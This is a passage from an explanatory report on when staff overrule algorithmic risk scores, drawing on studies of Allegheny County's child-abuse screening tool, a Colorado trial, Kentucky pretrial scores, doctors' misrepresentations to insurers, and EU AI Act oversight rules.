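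However, the increase in lying was small. Robeznieks (2005), in *Would you fib for your patient?*, reports that 6% of doctors would misrepresent the facts if they felt there was enough time to appeal, and 13% if there wasn't. Among the public, 12% of those who thought doctors had time to appeal supported lying, compared with 50% of those who thought doctors didn't. If everyone fell into one of these two groups, the overall percentages imply that about seven in ten doctors thought they lacked the time, compared with nearly four in ten members of the public. But beliefs about time are weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who already approve of lying may be more likely to say that appeals take too long.

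Werner's experiment measured doctors' attitudes, not their behaviour when filing real claims. A doctor who chooses to appeal on a questionnaire may decide differently at the end of a long day. Daniel Sulmasy, who worked on the earlier survey by Freeman and colleagues, told the Los Angeles Times that many doctors suffer from "appeal fatigue" after fighting too many cases. Because every doctor in the experiment could choose to appeal, it compared better and worse appeals processes and can't show what happens when an insurer introduces one for the first time.

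The effect of fear of punishment is harder to assess. Robeznieks reports that 56% of doctors in Wynia's survey said worries about fraud stopped them from exaggerating. But such worries made no detectable difference to whether doctors had actually exaggerated.

Kate Scannell, a doctor who directed an ethics programme at the health organisation Kaiser Permanente, told Robeznieks that insurers should drop prior authorisation for anything a doctor finds medically necessary. That would remove the reason for this kind of lie, but it would also remove a check on overused treatments. Susan Pisano, a spokeswoman for the insurers, said authorisation existed to provide that check. She also said the most common reason requests were not approved was a lack of information. If so, a quick way to add true information might prevent some lies without weakening the rule.

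### A child-abuse score that staff could reject

Staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, disagreed openly with a trained model thousands of times. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, introduced in August 2016, helps them decide which reports to investigate. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe how its first version worked:

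- A caseworker took the call, looked up the family's records, judged how much danger the children were in and recommended whether to investigate.
- Only then did the caseworker run the tool. One model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. Another predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it did.
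- The tool showed the highest score that either model gave any child in the family, from 1 to 20.
- A supervisor read the report and the score and made the final decision.

If a child's foster care score was 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation. A supervisor could still decide against investigating, but had to document the reasons.

Although the instruction was called "mandatory", Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors rejected it for 21% of the children it covered. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), an earlier analysis that used slightly different data, put the figure at about a third. Counsellors in Poland, who also had to justify their changes, overruled only 0.58% of profiles in the early months.

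The difference probably comes largely from how the work was organised. In Allegheny a supervisor reviewed every case anyway, so overruling the tool took little extra work. The caseworker had also formed an opinion before seeing the score, whereas a Polish counsellor had only a few minutes to produce the profile and decide whether it was right. The county could investigate only as many families as it had staff for, which gave supervisors another reason to turn down cases the tool recommended accepting.

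### When the scores were wrong

A technical fault gave researchers an unusual chance to see whether staff overruled the tool in the right cases. The software miscalculated some of the facts about families, often recording a zero where the records showed something else. It therefore showed some wrong scores, most of them too low, and staff didn't know about the problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done in 11,802 cases. This is what happened when the screen showed a score between 11 and 15:

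| Correct score | Share of cases investigated | Share of investigated cases in which the family then got services |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the score shown | Almost 60% | More than 50% |
| The same or lower | Around 30% | 15% |

Staff were about twice as likely to investigate when the tool had underestimated the risk, but they probably didn't work out that the score was wrong. If a zero had replaced a family's history with the agency, the caseworker could still see that history in the county's records, so the family would have looked worrying whatever the score.

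The last column suggests that the extra investigations were worthwhile. It isn't independent proof, because another social worker at the same agency decided whether to offer services and may have been worried by the same records.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Among cases with low or middling scores, they investigated families whose scores were too high about as often as families whose scores were correct. They did better at the top of the scale, where they investigated 66% of all the cases that the screen labelled mandatory but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. The override therefore corrected only some of the errors.

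Other evidence suggests that people correct a model mainly when it errs in the direction that worries them. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on judges in Maryland who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent crimes.

An override also depends on users having opinions of their own. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared Allegheny staff who had screened calls before the tool arrived with those who started later. The newer staff followed the score more closely, though they seemed to compensate for the fault about as well as their experienced colleagues. The researchers couldn't determine whose decisions were better. But as staff who have worked without the tool leave, disagreements with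 the model may become less common even if it hasn't improved.

### The gap between Black and white children

Cheng and colleagues found that staff reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children they investigated "from 20% to 9%", compared with what the tool alone would have done. This was not a fall over time, because the county never let the tool decide by itself. The 20% comes from a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more:

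| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff, with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

The hypothetical gap depends on the cut-off, and a cut-off of 15 gives the second-largest gap of any from 10 to 20. But the gap was smaller with staff than with the tool alone at every cut-off the researchers tried. Compared with what staff did before the tool existed, the improvement was only about 2 points.

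Most of the staff Cheng and colleagues interviewed hadn't set out to narrow the gap. One supervisor called it "not the intention, just the outcome". These staff thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services, which is more common among Black families, and too little to what the caller had just reported. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by members of the research team, quotes a worker who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

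In one case the researchers observed, a judge had asked the agency to look into the family of a child in custody. The family had used public mental health services more than 50 times. The caseworker predicted the score was "gonna be high", ran the tool and got a 20, but recommended against investigating because the child was already locked up.

In another case, the tool advised against investigating a mother who had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The caseworker wanted to investigate anyway, because someone had already reported the mother for much the same thing.

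A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that different rates could be justified if the children's needs differ. They also found that the tool was better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was trained to predict, but staff were often trying to answer a different question, such as whether a child was in danger now.

### Whether anyone falsified the score

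Allegheny staff made something of a game of guessing the score, and learned from it how the tool behaved. In a system like Wisconsin's, where caseworkers enter the ratings themselves, they would also have learned which ratings to falsify. Neither De-Arteaga's study nor Cheng's describes staff falsifying entries to change a score in Allegheny.

Falsification seems to have been common at the Wisconsin agency and not in Allegheny, and the override is only one possible explanation. Allegheny staff also had much less opportunity to enter false data. The tool took most of its information from county databases, and staff complained that it ignored the allegation, which is the part they wrote themselves. A caseworker could perhaps have changed the score by leaving a relative off the report, but couldn't just change a rating from 1 to 2. Also, no foster parent's income depended on the Allegheny score.

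The databases also protected staff's ability to disagree with the tool, because caseworkers could read the same records it used and check what it had missed. An organisation that fills in data automatically to stop false entries, as Gupta and Raja suggested for blood tests in Boston, may want to keep the original records available to users.

### A trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county, where staff had even more freedom to ignore the score. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, the software let them see scores only for randomly chosen families. The trial covered 4,681 children.

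The model predicted whether the county would remove a child from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14% and a score of 20 meant 48%. No score made an investigation compulsory. Managers encouraged teams to look at the score but didn't require them to, and the teams recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could. The training included examples of when to disagree with the score. For instance, a family with a long history might score high, but staff shouldn't investigate if the new report didn't describe anything that the law counts as abuse or neglect.

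Children whose scores were available to the teams had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries than children whose scores were not. A broader index of hospital visits linked to mistreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams didn't investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores, but they seem to have chosen better which ones to investigate. Their notes suggest that they spent more of the discussion on information the model didn't have, such as recent changes in the family.

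Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the score automatically, or had made investigation compulsory above some threshold. They concluded that staff who were free to disagree probably did better than either policy would have. The trial didn't test these policies, because letting the model decide alone wouldn't have been legal or practical.

The trial is only indirect evidence about false entries. It compared staff who had a score with staff who had none, and both groups were equally free to decide. As in Allegheny, the model used past records and not the new allegation, so staff had little to falsify. The trial does show that an organisation can let people reject a model whenever they want and still benefit from having it. This weakens a common argument for making overrides difficult, that staff will otherwise ignore the model.

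### What an override can teach the model's developers

Open disagreement can show developers where a model is wrong, and the Allegheny fault is a good example. Staff investigated around 30% of the families with the lowest displayed scores, a surprisingly high share for cases the tool rated low-risk. When De-Arteaga and colleagues substituted the correct scores, they found that staff had investigated very few of the families whose scores were truly that low. An overseer who had asked why staff kept investigating families with low displayed scores might have found the fault early.

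The scoring error went on for a long time. Cheng and colleagues date its end to December 2017, while Cheng and Chouldechova give February 2019, two and a half years after the tool was introduced. The rule about documenting reasons can't have helped much, because it applied only when supervisors refused to investigate a child with a very high score, and most of the wrong scores were too low. The first version of the tool didn't require staff to give a reason for investigating a family with a low score.

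If staff had been able to raise those low scores with false data, the fault would have been even harder to find, because the records would have shown high scores followed by investigations, as the designers intended.

The reasons people give for overruling a model are useful too. Allegheny staff told Cheng and colleagues that the tool gave high scores to families the county had just investigated and cleared, because another caller had repeated the same allegation. A developer could respond by adding the result of the last investigation to the model. A record showing only that a supervisor rejected a score of 19 would be much less helpful.

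But asking for reasons makes an override slower, and slowness is one reason people make false entries. Choosing from a list of ready-made reasons is quicker, though Poland's counsellors still made few changes after they got one. A list also makes it easy to click on something untrue. Suppose a drug alert offers "patient has taken this before" as the first reason for ignoring it. Of 100 doctors who choose that reason, perhaps 30 mean it and the other 70 just want to move on. If a developer then switches off the alert for every patient who has taken the drug before, the hospital will lose a warning because of 70 false override reasons.

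The Colorado teams avoided some of this problem because they were already taking notes on each discussion. Researchers could analyse those notes without asking anyone to fill in another field.

### When overriding makes decisions worse

The most serious drawback of easy overrides is favouritism. Kentucky gave its judges risk scores for people awaiting trial, with a default recommendation to release those at low or moderate risk without money bail. Cheng and Chouldechova recount that judges rejected the recommendation more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with more white residents were also more likely to follow the recommendation for low-risk defendants. According to Cheng and colleagues, the resulting decisions were more racially unequal than either the tool's recommendations or the judges' decisions before they had the tool.

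Staff who were free to disagree with the model narrowed a racial gap in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, but widened one in Kentucky. The Allegheny staff worked in teams and reviewed each other's decisions, which may have helped narrow the gap. In Colorado, the tool reduced inequality more when larger teams used it.

False entries can also involve favouritism, as Lipsky's warning about favoured clients suggests. But Kentucky's judges left a record of the tool's recommendations and their own decisions, so a researcher could compare how they treated Black and white defendants with the same score. If the judges had changed the answers that produced the score, the defendants they treated harshly would simply have looked riskier.

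Another drawback is that people may overrule a model that is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast *automation bias*, which leads people to follow a model despite signs that it is wrong, with *algorithm aversion*, which leads them to ignore it after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than they are. They cite experiments in which people rejected highly reliable predictions, or knowingly gave up some accuracy to have more control. In an online experiment described by Cheng and Chouldechova, people who saw a risk score for defendants predicted less accurately than the score did, and were poor at judging both their own accuracy and the score's. The participants were paid online workers with no experience of the courts, so professionals might do better.

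A limited override could be a reasonable compromise. Cheng and Chouldechova cite an experiment in which people became more willing to rely on a model if they could adjust its predictions even slightly. A small adjustment would be enough for a user who thinks the score is a few points off, but not for one who thinks the model leaves out something essential. The Boost feature for insulin pumps is a little like a limited override, since the algorithm still controls the dose.

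Limits on overrides can also lead staff to enter false data again. If managers criticise staff who often overrule the model, a false entry becomes safer than an override because it is recorded as agreement with the model. The Swiss loan officers faced a mild version of this when credit officers reversed their overrides, and the experienced loan officers relied more on subjective answers instead. A manager who wants fewer bad overrides would do better to check how a sample of them turned out than to set a target for the total number.

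People may also use overrides for cases that don't deserve them. The exception points for liver cancer patients in the United States were probably too generous. But because the points were official, the people in charge could see who was getting them and change the rule for everyone at once.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will require many organisations to give someone the power to overrule a model. This applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including most that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Developers must design each system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

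An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as some medical devices.

These rules would matter to a bank like the large European one, whose loan officers had no way to overrule a failing score. But the bank could comply by giving the power to a few people at head office, and an officer with a customer waiting might still find it quicker to change the figures. The Act requires that the people responsible for oversight be able to override the model, but it doesn't guarantee a quick decision for everyone who enters data, or protect them from a manager who dislikes disagreement.

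Some of these models may also fall outside the Act, which isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people. That could exclude a points table like Poland's, even though its effects on unemployed people were as serious as those of many trained models.

### The missing before-and-after study

No published study appears to have counted false entries before and after an organisation introduced an override. The closest case is Germany's liver programmes, but the effect of their new exception to the alcohol rule can't be separated from the effects of the criminal penalties and inspections.

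A hospital could run a proper test by introducing an override on some wards before others and checking entries against laboratory results. In Boston, the entries most likely to be lies made up 1.2% of orders for the scan. A trial would need about 3,900 orders with the new override and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.6%. The emergency department there ordered the scan for 1,296 patients in 2011, so at that rate a trial in one hospital would take about six years. Several hospitals could finish much faster together, or researchers could choose a system in which false entries are more common.

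The researchers would have to count overrides as well as false entries. Suppose false entries fell from 40 to 10 per 1,000 orders after a hospital added an override option. If overrides rose by 30, people had probably switched from entering false data to disagreeing openly. If overrides rose by 100, most of the new ones would have come from doctors who used to follow the software's advice. The hospital would then need to know what happened to those patients, because the override option could have made the records more accurate but the decisions worse.
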